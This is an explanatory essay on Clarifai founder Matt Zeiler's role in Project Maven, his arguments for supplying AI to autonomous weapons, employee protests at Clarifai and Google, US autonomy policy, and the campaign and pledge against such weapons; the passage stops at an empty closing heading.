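# Matt Zeiler's case for autonomous weapons, and Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

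## What is an autonomous weapon, and what did Clarifai do for Project Maven?

Matt Zeiler is a computer scientist who founded the image-recognition company Clarifai in 2013. In 2017 Clarifai joined Project Maven, which the Pentagon had begun that April to apply AI to drone video. In 2019 Zeiler, as Clarifai's chief executive, said in NPR's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons* that he expected the company's technology to end up in autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. By then Google, which had also worked on Maven, had decided to leave the project, and thousands of AI researchers had promised not to help make such weapons.

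Neither Maven in 2017 nor Clarifai's known work for it was an autonomous weapon. Clarifai specialized in object detection, software that finds and labels things such as people or vehicles in images or video. How far object detection is from a weapon that picks its own targets depends on what else happens between detecting an object and attacking it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe autonomy by the role a person plays in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person supervises and can stop the weapon, but need not approve each attack. With a human out of the loop, the weapon operates after activation with nobody able to intervene.

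The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, classifies a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input. This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can stop. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the individual target or a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. If the operator chooses only a model of tank and the weapon finds examples of it, the weapon does not qualify as semi-autonomous.

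The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, falls on the autonomous side of that line. A crew launches it toward an area where they expect enemy air-defense radars. It circles until it detects a signal that matches a radar type in its memory, then dives onto the source. The crew has chosen the area and the kind of target, but nobody has chosen the particular radar. The same company's later Harop carries a camera and a data link, so an operator can watch the picture, pick the target and call off the dive. Used that way, it has a human in the loop. The Harpy is the more autonomous of the two, yet it needs no image recognition because it finds radars by their transmissions. People and trucks mostly don't transmit, so a weapon meant to hunt them needs something like Clarifai's software.

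### From a video frame to a strike

When a drone films a pickup truck on a dirt road, the computer receives each frame of the video as a grid of numbers, with one set for each pixel. An object-detection program draws boxes around parts of the picture and gives each box a label and a score, such as "vehicle" at 0.87. The score measures how well the pixels match patterns the program learned from training images that people had labeled by hand (150,000 of them for Maven by December 2017). An engineer sets the score above which a box appears on the screen. A lower setting detects more trucks but also mistakes more rocks for trucks. Other software can link the boxes from one frame to the next to track the truck as it moves.

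Identification comes after detection and means working out whose truck it is and what the people in it are doing, which the picture may not show. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) gives the example of a child crouched by a roadside, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A detector would put the same box around the child in all four cases. Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, argues that soldiers decide which it is by inferring intent from context.

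Someone then has to decide whether to attack, judging whether the law of war and the rules of engagement permit it, who else is nearby, and whether the target is worth attacking. The attack involves assigning a weapon, giving it a location, releasing it and guiding it to the truck.

To make the whole sequence autonomous, an engineer could leave the detector as it is but would have to add three things. The first is a rule that turns labels into targets, such as "any vehicle of this type inside this area". The second is a way to convert a box on a screen into a position on the ground, or to keep the weapon's own camera locked on the object. The third is a connection to the controls that release or steer the weapon. The designer would also have to leave out the step where a person approves the attack, which may be the easiest part of the engineering once the other connections exist.

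American policy puts the boundary in the same place. Under the directive, software in a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, alert an operator to them, rank the selected targets, time the shot and guide the munition, so long as an operator keeps control over selecting the target. Almost every step can therefore be automated without the weapon counting as autonomous. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so a program that draws boxes around objects for an analyst can fall outside it, but the same program would be covered if it were part of a missile's seeker.

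Object detection is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A program that finds people in aerial images can find earthquake survivors or fighters. Retraining it for a new purpose requires new labeled pictures, and its supplier may have little say over what a customer later connects to its output. Ramos draws the line between AI that informs a lethal decision and AI that makes it. That depends on how the detector is used, so inspecting its code would not show whether it informs the decision or makes it.

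### Zeiler's company

Zeiler's doctoral research was on convolutional neural networks, programs that recognize images by passing them through layers of learned pattern detectors. In a 2013 paper, he and the computer scientist Rob Fergus showed how to project a layer's activity back onto the image, so that a researcher could see which patterns had activated it. Early layers responded to edges and colors, and later ones to textures and then to parts of objects, such as dogs' faces. He placed in the top five of that year's ImageNet challenge, then the best-known image-recognition contest, and founded Clarifai.

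Clarifai's early business was mostly civilian. Clients used its software to comb web forums for inappropriate images or sort items in online stores, and doctors used it to spot diseases, according to Bloomberg's 2018 article *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy*. But most of the contracts were small, a few customers supplied most of the revenue, and a person familiar with the company's finances told Bloomberg that sales were slow in 2017. Zeiler said the company, which had raised $40 million, had no cash-flow problems.

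### How Maven grew

The Pentagon told NPR that Maven's first task was to use computer vision for drones in the campaign against ISIS. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) describes how the project began, drawing on a book about it by the journalist Katrina Manson. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who would run Maven until late 2021, needed a demonstration for Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense. A colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration persuaded Work, who approved the project and wanted AI in the field by the end of the year.

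The team met the deadline by deploying the software in Somalia, where special operators found it useless and disconnected it. Early detections were often wrong, but use spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, and Maven's algorithms began to process text, photographs and security-camera footage as well as drone video. The data-analysis company Palantir built the platform that became Maven Smart System, which combines the detections with other intelligence. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. In 2022 the corps was using it to pass the locations of possible Russian targets to Ukraine, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. NATO acquired its own version in 2025.

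Maven became a targeting system, and Manson reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from the book, that Cukor and his backers had wanted from the outset to use AI to help target people and objects. If so, Clarifai's engineers in 2017 were supplying the first step of a process whose later steps the customer already had in mind.

An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's mapping and imagery agency, told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under a hundred to a thousand. Adding large language models, the technology behind chatbots, raised it to five thousand. These figures come from one official and describe capacity. They don't measure how many strikes were carried out or how many targets were correct.

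Maven Smart System still has a human in the loop, but Kraus notes that the person's role can become very small. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Such approval meets the definition of a human in the loop, but it is unclear how much judgment it involves. Manson also reports that algorithms developed under Maven now run on autonomous drone boats. She learned of at least two secret weapons, one in the air and one in the water, with AI targeting systems that could choose and kill targets entirely on their own. Both are for the defense of Taiwan.

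### Clarifai's contract

The Pentagon hired Clarifai in the summer of 2017. Bloomberg reported that about ten people worked on the project, and three people familiar with it said it was much larger than any of the company's commercial deals. Amy Liu, a former employee who worked on Maven, put its value at $7 million over six months. Clarifai would not discuss the amount, so she is the only source for that figure. It would be about 44% of the $16 million that Bloomberg gives as Maven's allocation for fiscal 2018, or 10% of the $70 million often quoted as the project's initial funding.

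It is less clear exactly what the ten people built, because the contract required secrecy. Axios' *AI company working on DOD project reportedly breached* described Maven in 2018 as a program to identify elements such as people or vehicles in drone footage. Sean Alger, whom Clarifai hired that May to build up its government business, told Bloomberg that the company had products for aerial and satellite images that "detect objects and the type of object". Both descriptions fit the detection step, and neither mentions software that chose targets or controlled a weapon.

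The team at first worked in a windowless room with its glass doors covered. Zeiler told NPR that everyone on the project knew what it was about and had a briefing "before even writing a single line of code". But an employee who worked directly on it told NPR that many people in the room were not entirely clear what the technology was for. Three former employees told Bloomberg that Zeiler did not at first fully explain the project even to those working on it. An email to the team later mentioned Project Maven by name. These accounts may be compatible, since a briefing can be truthful about the customer and vague about the use, but the former employees plainly felt that Zeiler had kept something from them.

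Three people told Bloomberg that Clarifai had discussed military contracts some years earlier and decided to avoid them, along with work for the pornography industry. Zeiler acknowledged early discussions but said he had never ruled out working with the military. He also rejected a former employee's description of Maven as a lifeline for the company. At least two employees left because of the turn to military work. Zeiler said two people asked to move off the project, one because of a personal objection to working with the government. The objectors told Bloomberg they could not say how many colleagues agreed with them.

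Clarifai's role became public in June 2018 through a separate dispute. Wired reported a former employee's allegation that a Russian source had breached a company server and that Clarifai had been slow to tell the Pentagon. Zeiler replied that an "untargeted bot" had entered one server without reaching any data, algorithms or code, and that the company had notified the Defense Department.

Zeiler defended the Maven work in a blog post, and later that year Clarifai announced Neural Net One, a Washington subsidiary for government work only. It had a staff of 11, more than a tenth of the company, and planned to work on defense, intelligence, disaster relief, border security and environmental monitoring. Zeiler told Bloomberg that he had always seen the Maven contract as a tryout with the Defense Department, which suggests that he wanted long-term military business well before his staff debated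 it openly.

### What American policy requires

The original Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter signed as deputy secretary of defense in November 2012, was in force while Clarifai worked on Maven. Its definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, is almost word for word the one in the 2023 revision. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said the directive did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system.

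The directive's central requirement is that designers build these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. A commander can exercise that judgment by approving each shot, or by deciding to send a weapon like the Harpy over a certain area for a certain time and leaving the rest to the machine. The directive therefore doesn't require a human in the loop, though many readers think it does. When a commander delegates in this way, the weapon must complete its attacks within the intended time and area, and otherwise break off or ask an operator for more input.

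The directive's approval process also suggests that a person need not approve every attack, since such a rule would leave no autonomous weapons to review. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts some supervised weapons, such as those that defend bases or ships by shooting down incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

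Pentagon officials have not always kept the distinction clear. In June 2026, one told NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may describe the military's practice so far, but the directive does not require it, so a future commander could depart from that practice without breaking the rule.

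The directive did not change in 2025. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on June 5, orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The wording discussed above is from the January 2023 version, and it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued the new one.

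"Appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would put the phrase into law and spell out more of what it involves. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if it failed. The military would also have to keep records of how the weapon selected its targets. These safeguards would keep a human on the loop. The draft would forbid AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but for other weapons the listed safeguards do not require a person to approve each attack.

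## What did Zeiler say about autonomous weapons, and did he call them ethical?

Zeiler said in 2019 that he expected Clarifai's technology to end up in autonomous weapons. He still argued for supplying the military, saying that more accurate weapons would save lives and that China was already building autonomous ones. He is not known to have called such weapons ethical. Anyone who attributes that view to him is inferring it, mostly from his argument about accuracy.

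### From saving lives to autonomous weapons

When Wired asked about Project Maven in June 2018, Zeiler at first declined to confirm that Clarifai was involved. According to Bloomberg, he published a defense of the work the next day. In that post, *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (Clarifai, June 13, 2018), he wrote that the goal was "to save the lives of soldiers and civilians alike". He did not mention weapons or explain how labeling objects in drone video would save lives. He mentioned disaster response and search and rescue as civilian uses for what the company was developing, and said he expected more government customers.

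Zeiler also wrote that Clarifai was using "the same widely-available version" of its technology that any developer or business could get, presumably to reassure readers that the company had no secret military product. But a company that sells the same software to everyone may not know how each buyer uses it, and that became one of his employees' main worries.

Zeiler's interview with Bloomberg appeared around December 6, 2018, the day Clarifai (2018) announced its government subsidiary, Neural Net One. He said government contracting "has the potential to grow faster than the commercial side". He expected disputes like the one over Maven to become less common as people accepted that the technology was useful. His example was a child abducted at a grocery store, whose parents would surely want the search to use the best technology rather than 1970s tools. "It's a tradeoff," he said. The example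 is odd, since the staff who objected to Maven were worried about drones.

He also said the company had spent several months developing an ethics department. Cade Metz reported in *Is Ethical A.I. Even Possible?* (The New York Times, March 1, 2019) that Clarifai had announced an ethics post and then dropped it.

### O'Sullivan's letter and the staff meeting

Liz O'Sullivan joined Clarifai in early 2017 and became its director of customer solutions. She learned about the military work gradually and, by her own account, struggled with it for months. On the night of January 16, 2019, she sent Zeiler a letter and copied the whole staff. "We have serious concerns about recent events," she wrote, according to NPR. She asked whether he would tell employees who the customers were and vet how those customers used the software.

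She was writing for a group of employees, according to Maldonado (2019), in *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out*, and the letter asked Zeiler to commit to a series of ethical measures. In ACLU's *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company’s Work* (2019), O'Sullivan recalled that she had also asked him to sign a pledge never to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons. (Her description of it mixes up the 2015 open letter and the 2018 pledge.)

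One of her questions was especially relevant to Clarifai as a supplier of components. UNC Alumni's *Sounding an Alarm About AI* quotes her asking whether any private company could know if its object recognition would end up on drones able to make a lethal decision "without a human in the loop". If it could not, then even with good intentions Zeiler could not honestly promise that the software would stay out of autonomous weapons, and he could only refuse military customers or accept the risk.

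Zeiler answered at a staff meeting about a week later. O'Sullivan resigned the next day because, according to The Markup, the company was unwilling to make the pledge. But former employees told NPR that plenty of people at Clarifai were comfortable working on Maven. Sean Alger, who ran the government business, had told Bloomberg in December that an internal poll showed a positive response, though he gave no figures.

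The published accounts of what Zeiler told the meeting differ in one important respect.

| Account | What Zeiler told the staff |
|---|---|
| Three anonymous people, in The New York Times, March 2019 | Clarifai's technology "would one day contribute" to autonomous weapons |
| O'Sullivan, writing for the ACLU, March 2019 | He was "totally willing to sell" autonomous weapons technology to the government |
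| O'Sullivan, speaking to NPR, May 2019 | The technology "was likely to be used for weapons", including autonomous ones |
| Maldonado, August 2019 | Clarifai "likely would provide tech for autonomous weapons" |

In all four accounts, Zeiler connected the company's technology with autonomous weapons. O'Sullivan's ACLU essay is the only one in which he announced that he was willing to sell it for that purpose. She cited the Times, but the three people quoted there described a future contribution, not an offer to sell. Two months later, her wording to NPR was much closer to theirs. In the essay, she may have been summarizing a longer answer, or its tone, as she understood it. Without a transcript, the milder version is safer to rely on, since several people gave it and Zeiler did not deny it when NPR asked him.

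### A prediction, a willingness and a moral judgment

Zeiler made his clearest on-the-record statement to NPR in May 2019. He said Clarifai was "not going to be building missiles, or any kind of stuff like that", but that its technology would be useful for them. Through partnerships with the Defense Department and other contractors, he added, "I do think it will make its way into autonomous weapons."

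Zeiler was predicting the result of his own company's partnerships while looking for more of them, and he had just turned down a request to rule that result out. So although people can predict things they dislike, it's fair to say that he was willing to supply technology he expected others to put into autonomous weapons. O'Sullivan's ACLU essay implies that he would also have signed a contract expressly to equip such a weapon, but nothing he said on the record settles whether he would have.

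Zeiler came closest to calling autonomous weapons ethical in the 2018 blog post, where he called the goal of saving lives "unequivocally aligned with our mission" and named responsibility as one of the company's core values. But he was writing about Maven, which at that point was software for analyzing drone video. He may have used the word "ethical" to describe autonomous weapons at the staff meeting, but none of the people who described the meeting reported it. The word also appears in coverage of the planned ethics department and the measures O'Sullivan asked for, and in the headline of the Times article, which may be why it became associated with his position.

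In the remarks NPR quoted, Zeiler also did not say whether he meant a weapon with a human on the loop or one that nobody could call back. Nor did he say whether there was any kind of autonomous weapon he would refuse to supply.

### The accuracy argument

In a statement to the Times, Zeiler argued that AI makes weapons more accurate and so reduces deaths among civilians and friendly forces. He made much the same case to NPR. Put in order, it runs:

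1. Soldiers have missions to carry out, and some of these involve attacking people or things.
2. AI makes weapons more accurate.
3. More accurate weapons kill fewer civilians and fewer friendly troops.
4. A company that supplies such AI to the military therefore helps to save lives.

"At the end of the day, they're out there to do a mission," Zeiler told NPR. If the attack will happen anyway, the only choice left is between a more accurate attack and a less accurate one, and it is hard to favor the less accurate one. O'Sullivan was asking a different question: "should we be building this at all?" Her essay includes the worry that autonomous weapons would make governments readier to attack. If that is right, the number of attacks isn't fixed, and Zeiler's comparison leaves out the additional attacks.

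Zeiler acknowledged that "in the worst case" there might be a human life at the other end, but he said that in many cases the target might be a weapons cache with nobody around, or a bridge whose destruction would slow down an enemy. Object detection could help the military find either one while a person still approved the attack, so these examples support better targeting but don't show a need for autonomy.

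The argument supports autonomous weapons only if a weapon that chooses its own targets will be more accurate than one with a human in the loop. Zeiler apparently believed this, since Metz reported him as arguing that autonomous weapons would save lives by being more accurate. But his statement to the Times was about AI in weapons generally, including many that aren't autonomous, such as a missile that a person aims and software then guides.

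To conclude from this that autonomous weapons are ethical, one must also assume that a weapon is ethical if it saves lives overall. Zeiler never stated that assumption. His argument would be enough for people who accept it. Others think it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill a person even if the machine makes fewer mistakes, and they could accept all four of his numbered steps without changing their minds.

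In her ACLU essay, O'Sullivan described an argument for autonomy that Zeiler is not known to have made. She explained that drone pilots depend on video streamed halfway around the world, which can drop out at the critical moment. An enemy can also jam the signal, leaving the person in the loop useless. A drone that carries its own instructions could keep operating without the link. She rejected this as a sufficient reason for autonomy, but it is a reason to remove the operator. Greater accuracy is a reason to do so only if the operator causes the errors.

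### The China argument

Zeiler's second argument, as NPR paraphrased it, was that countries like China were already building autonomous weapons and the United States needed to step up its own efforts. NPR did not report which Chinese weapons he meant or how he knew of them. His reasoning seems to be that rivals will have these weapons whatever American companies do, and that the United States would be worse off without them, so American companies should help provide them.

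This argument would apply even if autonomous weapons were no more accurate than existing ones, provided they were faster, cheaper or harder to jam. Unlike the accuracy argument, it gives a reason to build autonomous weapons in particular. But it has even less to do with whether they are ethical. A person could think the world would be better without autonomous weapons and still not want China to be the only country that has them.

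Zeiler had already expressed a milder form of the idea in the Neural Net One announcement, where he said the subsidiary would "help the U.S. lead the world" in developing AI applications for protection. In her essay, O'Sullivan listed Russian and Chinese work on the technology among the reasons people give for building it, but proposed an international ban instead. After leaving Clarifai, she joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and attended a UN conference as part of its delegation, as she wrote in NBC's *The killer robots are coming. Here's our best shot at stopping them*.

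### Clarifai's military work after 2018

Clarifai took the route Zeiler had described, working through partnerships with the Defense Department and other contractors. It announced that it was supplying object-detection models to Palantir for the first phase of an Army program called TITAN, the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node. TITAN is a ground station that combines data from sensors in space, in the air and on the ground. Zeiler said the work would help the Army use these sources in "intelligence and military operations". Robert Ashley, a retired lieutenant general, told Army Technology that precise targeting depends on seeing precisely. Zeiler had not explained this link between object detection and accuracy in 2018.

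TITAN has since gone into production. In September 2026 the Army signed contracts worth $192 million with Palantir and the weapons company Anduril for eight of the trucks. According to Axios' *Army taps Palantir for 8 AI-fueled TITAN trucks* (2026), the goal is to "find, track, shoot and kill more accurately from farther away". Clarifai's models went into the design of a prototype, but it is unclear whether the production trucks use them. Either way, TITAN supplies targeting information and is not itself an autonomous weapon.

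Clarifai also signed a research agreement for the Army to evaluate Scribe Labeler, its tool for labeling training images, on infrared and night-vision data. Army Technology quoted Zeiler as saying he wanted to help the military "deploy combat-ready AI", whereas in 2018 he had preferred to talk about disaster response.

In another announcement, about aircraft maintenance, Clarifai listed what it provided to the Defense Department, including object detection, object tracking, facial recognition and geolocation. The announcement doesn't make clear whether geolocation means placing a detected object on a map. If it does, Clarifai was supplying one of the pieces an engineer would have to add to a detector to make an autonomous weapon, though the same function is useful to an analyst who only wants to know where a truck is.

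Two recent contracts with the Air Force Research Laboratory involve work similar to the original Maven task. Under the first, which Clarifai (2025) announced on April 29, 2025, the company is to automate the identification and labeling of objects in full-motion video to reduce analysts' workload. Clarifai said its platform can also run on classified networks and on "edge devices", small computers close to the sensor. The announcement describes a tool for analysts, though a detector on board a drone would also suit an autonomous weapon because it would keep working if the radio link failed.

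The second contract, awarded in March 2026, is for using AI to get more intelligence from imagery. HigherGov's *FA864926P0013* (2026) lists it at up to $1,249,676, running until December 2027 and needing an estimated three full-time staff. That maximum is about what Clarifai earned from Maven in a month, if Amy Liu's figure for that contract is right. There is no known public evidence that any of this software has gone into an autonomous weapon. But work on such weapons is often secret, so the lack of evidence doesn't count for much against Zeiler's prediction.

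Zeiler seems to have said little more about the subject. In a later Times article about facial recognition, which UNC Alumni quoted, he argued that people would have to place "some level of trust" in companies like his to use powerful tools well. This is nearly the opposite of what O'Sullivan had requested, which was commitments that employees could hold Zeiler to.

In May 2026, Zeiler joined the cloud-computing company Nebius as senior vice president of research, taking Clarifai's core engineering team with him. In Clarifai's *The Next Chapter* (2026), he wrote that he would work on AI agents, world models and long-term memory, and did not discuss weapons. Nebius licensed Clarifai's software for running AI models efficiently, but not its older computer-vision models or anything connected with its US government and defense programs (Nebius, 2026).

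## What did Google, the campaign and the 2018 pledge each rule out?

Google let its Project Maven contract lapse and promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons of any kind, but it dropped that promise in 2025. It took no position on whether an autonomous weapon could be ethical. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots seeks a treaty against autonomous weapons in particular, and people who signed the 2018 pledge promised not to help make or use them.

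### Google's objection to Maven

Google joined Maven in September 2017, a few months after Clarifai. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had tried to conceal its role by working through the contractor ECS Federal. When journalists revealed the contract in March 2018, Google defended it much as Zeiler would defend Clarifai's work that June. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Google, other companies must endorse ban* quotes a statement in which Google called the work "non-offensive" and said that any Google Cloud customer could get the same object-recognition software. Google added that the technology flagged images for human review and was "intended to save lives".

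Many employees were not persuaded. In April they sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, an open letter that more than 4,000 of them eventually signed. The letter, as printed in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, begins, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked Pichai to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

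Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees replied that once Google had delivered it, the military could easily use it to help with those tasks. O'Sullivan raised the same problem at Clarifai nine months later. The Google employees also argued that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent".

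The letter does not mention autonomous weapons. Kate Conger, who covered the dispute for Gizmodo, told PBS that some employees opposed any military work, while others feared that a computer would eventually decide whether to carry out a drone strike. A demand that Google build no warfare technology suited both groups.

*Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about a dozen people resigned. On June 1, 2018, Greene told her staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune (2018). She said the company would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for it, according to a Gizmodo story excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven*. She is not known to have said the work was wrong.

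Google's executives gave up Maven but did not promise to turn down other military AI contracts. They had played Maven down as a $9 million contract, though The Intercept found that they expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

In its AI Principles, published on June 7, Google said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons, or for any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". The clause applies both to a missile that a soldier aims and to one that picks its own target.

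It is less clear that the clause covered Maven. By Google's account, the software only flagged images for people to review, so its principal purpose was not to injure anyone. An employee could have replied that finding trucks for a drone crew facilitates injury fairly directly. Google had already decided to let the contract lapse, so it did not have to decide whether the clause applied.

Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It also promised "appropriate human direction and control" over its own AI. But Google did not say in its principles whether anyone else should build autonomous weapons, or whether there should be a treaty against them. It may have thought such weapons were wrong, or only that Google should not make them.

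Google DeepMind, an AI lab that shares Google's parent company, had gone further. In 2016 it told a UK parliamentary committee that it supported a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control.

### What the withdrawal changed

The withdrawal seems to have had little effect on the Pentagon at first. Google's algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. After that, Kraus writes, a different company maintained the same algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

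Google did not end all its involvement in Project Maven. In March 2019, The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, repeated that the company would not renew the contract. But TechSpot noted that Walker also said an unnamed contractor would take over and use Google's basic cloud-computing service for some of the work.

Google withdrew from Maven, but Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir all worked on it. Sean Alger, who ran Clarifai's government business, told Bloomberg in December 2018 that Google was one of his largest competitors and that its leaving the market "only increases my chances of success". If he was right, Clarifai's departure would probably have helped some other supplier in the same way. This is reason to doubt that one company's refusal can stop this kind of work, though it doesn't show that a company should take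 part.

One member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten civilians in a US drone strike during the American withdrawal from Kabul in 2021. Maven had no part in the strike, but the team member wrote on LinkedIn that the ten would have lived if the effort to put AI on drone video had not been delayed. The claim holds only if the protest caused the delay and the software would have been good enough to change the decision to strike. Kraus reports the claim but gives no evidence that either is true.

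### Google's return to military AI

Google removed its clauses on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. It cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Google had won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in 2022. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched an AI platform for its staff that ran on Google's Gemini models.

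On April 28, 2026, the news site The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work and "any lawful government purpose". A day earlier, more than 580 employees had signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse. They argued that rejecting all classified work was the only way to be sure Google's AI did no harm there.

An agreement clearly exists. The War Department's (the Pentagon's new name) *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists Google among eight companies whose AI the department will put on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The detailed terms are less certain because they come from one unnamed person who spoke to The Information, and Reuters said in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify them.

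By that person's account, the contract says the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The restriction on weapons also covers target selection. The contract gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

If this is accurate, Google has objected only to autonomous weapons without "appropriate" oversight, not to all autonomous weapons. The Next Web reports that the contract doesn't define "appropriate". The Pentagon's directive uses the same word about human judgment but doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon could read Google's contract the same way. Google would struggle to find out if it did, because it cannot see what people do with its models on classified networks.

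Google has still turned down some weapons work. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software that would turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a swarm of drones. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but The Next Web, citing records reviewed by Bloomberg, reported that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. Under the 2018 principles, staff were to consider whether Google was providing a general-purpose tool or a custom one. Google seems to have kept that distinction after dropping the clause on weapons.

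### The campaign and the Geneva talks

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition that wants a UN treaty to ban what it calls fully autonomous weapons and require "meaningful human control" over lethal force. It had 130 member groups in 60 countries when O'Sullivan, by then one of its advisers, described it in the Nobel Women's Initiative's *I was ready to risk it all*.

The campaign applies that phrase to identifying a target as well as to selecting and attacking it, so campaigners might not accept an officer's rapid approval of a computer's suggestions as meaningful control. O'Sullivan told The Markup in 2021 that they wanted, at a minimum, to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people and in inhabited areas. They did not want to ban systems that shoot down incoming rockets.

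The campaign objects morally to any machine deciding to take a human life, in war or in policing, so this objection doesn't depend on how often the machine makes mistakes. Its legal objection is mainly about responsibility. In her ACLU essay, O'Sullivan pointed out that a soldier can answer for a decision to shoot, whereas even an algorithm's programmers may be unable to explain why it chose its target.

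In March 2018 the campaign wrote to the heads of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, asking them to promise never to help develop fully autonomous weapons and to publicly support a ban. In a later statement, the campaign criticized Maven because software that identifies objects could soon be identifying targets, but it did not call on Google to leave the project. Another group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, did call on Google to end the Maven contract, and its other demands included developing no military technology at all, according to the Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military*.

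Google's principles went beyond the campaign's first request by excluding every kind of weapon, but they did not meet the second. Google staff sent the campaign a copy of the principles and thanked it for its input.

Governments have been discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. By April 2018, 26 countries had backed some type of ban (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). China was one of them, although Zeiler warned that it was already building autonomous weapons. A government can build a weapon while saying it would accept a ban, and in 2021 O'Sullivan named China, with the United States, Russia, Australia and Israel, among the countries obstructing a treaty.

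On November 21, 2026, after five days of talks in Geneva, the 128 participating countries agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement left open whether the new rules would be binding, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International. One diplomat whose country supports new laws called the result "disappointing" but said it could have been much worse.

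### The 2018 pledge

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, announced its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* at an AI conference in Stockholm on July 18, 2018. Signatories promise not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support any of these activities. They also call on governments to adopt strong international laws against these weapons.

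The moral reason given in the 2018 pledge is that nobody should let a machine make "life-taking decisions for which others – or nobody – will be culpable". One practical reason is that if the weapons spread, killing would become easier, less risky for the killer and harder to trace, which would suit oppressive governments, especially those with good surveillance data. Another is that a single group could start an arms race that other countries had no means of controlling. Making the weapons more accurate would not remove any of these dangers, and might make some worse.

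When the pledge launched, 2,400 individuals and more than 160 companies and organizations, including DeepMind, supported it. Bloomberg counted over 3,100 people and 244 organizations that December. By April 2026 the pledge had 5,218 signatures.

Clarifai could have signed the 2018 pledge and stayed on Maven. Conn's announcement defines the weapons the pledge covers as those that can identify, target and kill a person without a human in the loop, and it expressly excludes drones under human control. DeepMind signed while Google still had eight months left on its Maven contract.

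The harder question for Clarifai is what counts as "support". The company would break the promise if it sold a detector to a company that was openly building an autonomous weapon, but probably not if it sold one to the Pentagon for its analysts and learned years later that someone had put it in a weapon. Zeiler expected that to happen, though, so he would have had a weaker excuse than most. To sign in good faith, he would have had to forbid such uses in his contracts and turn away customers who refused those terms. The pledge sets up no inspections or penalties, so his staff and the public would have had to hold him to it.

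### Which document did O'Sullivan mean?

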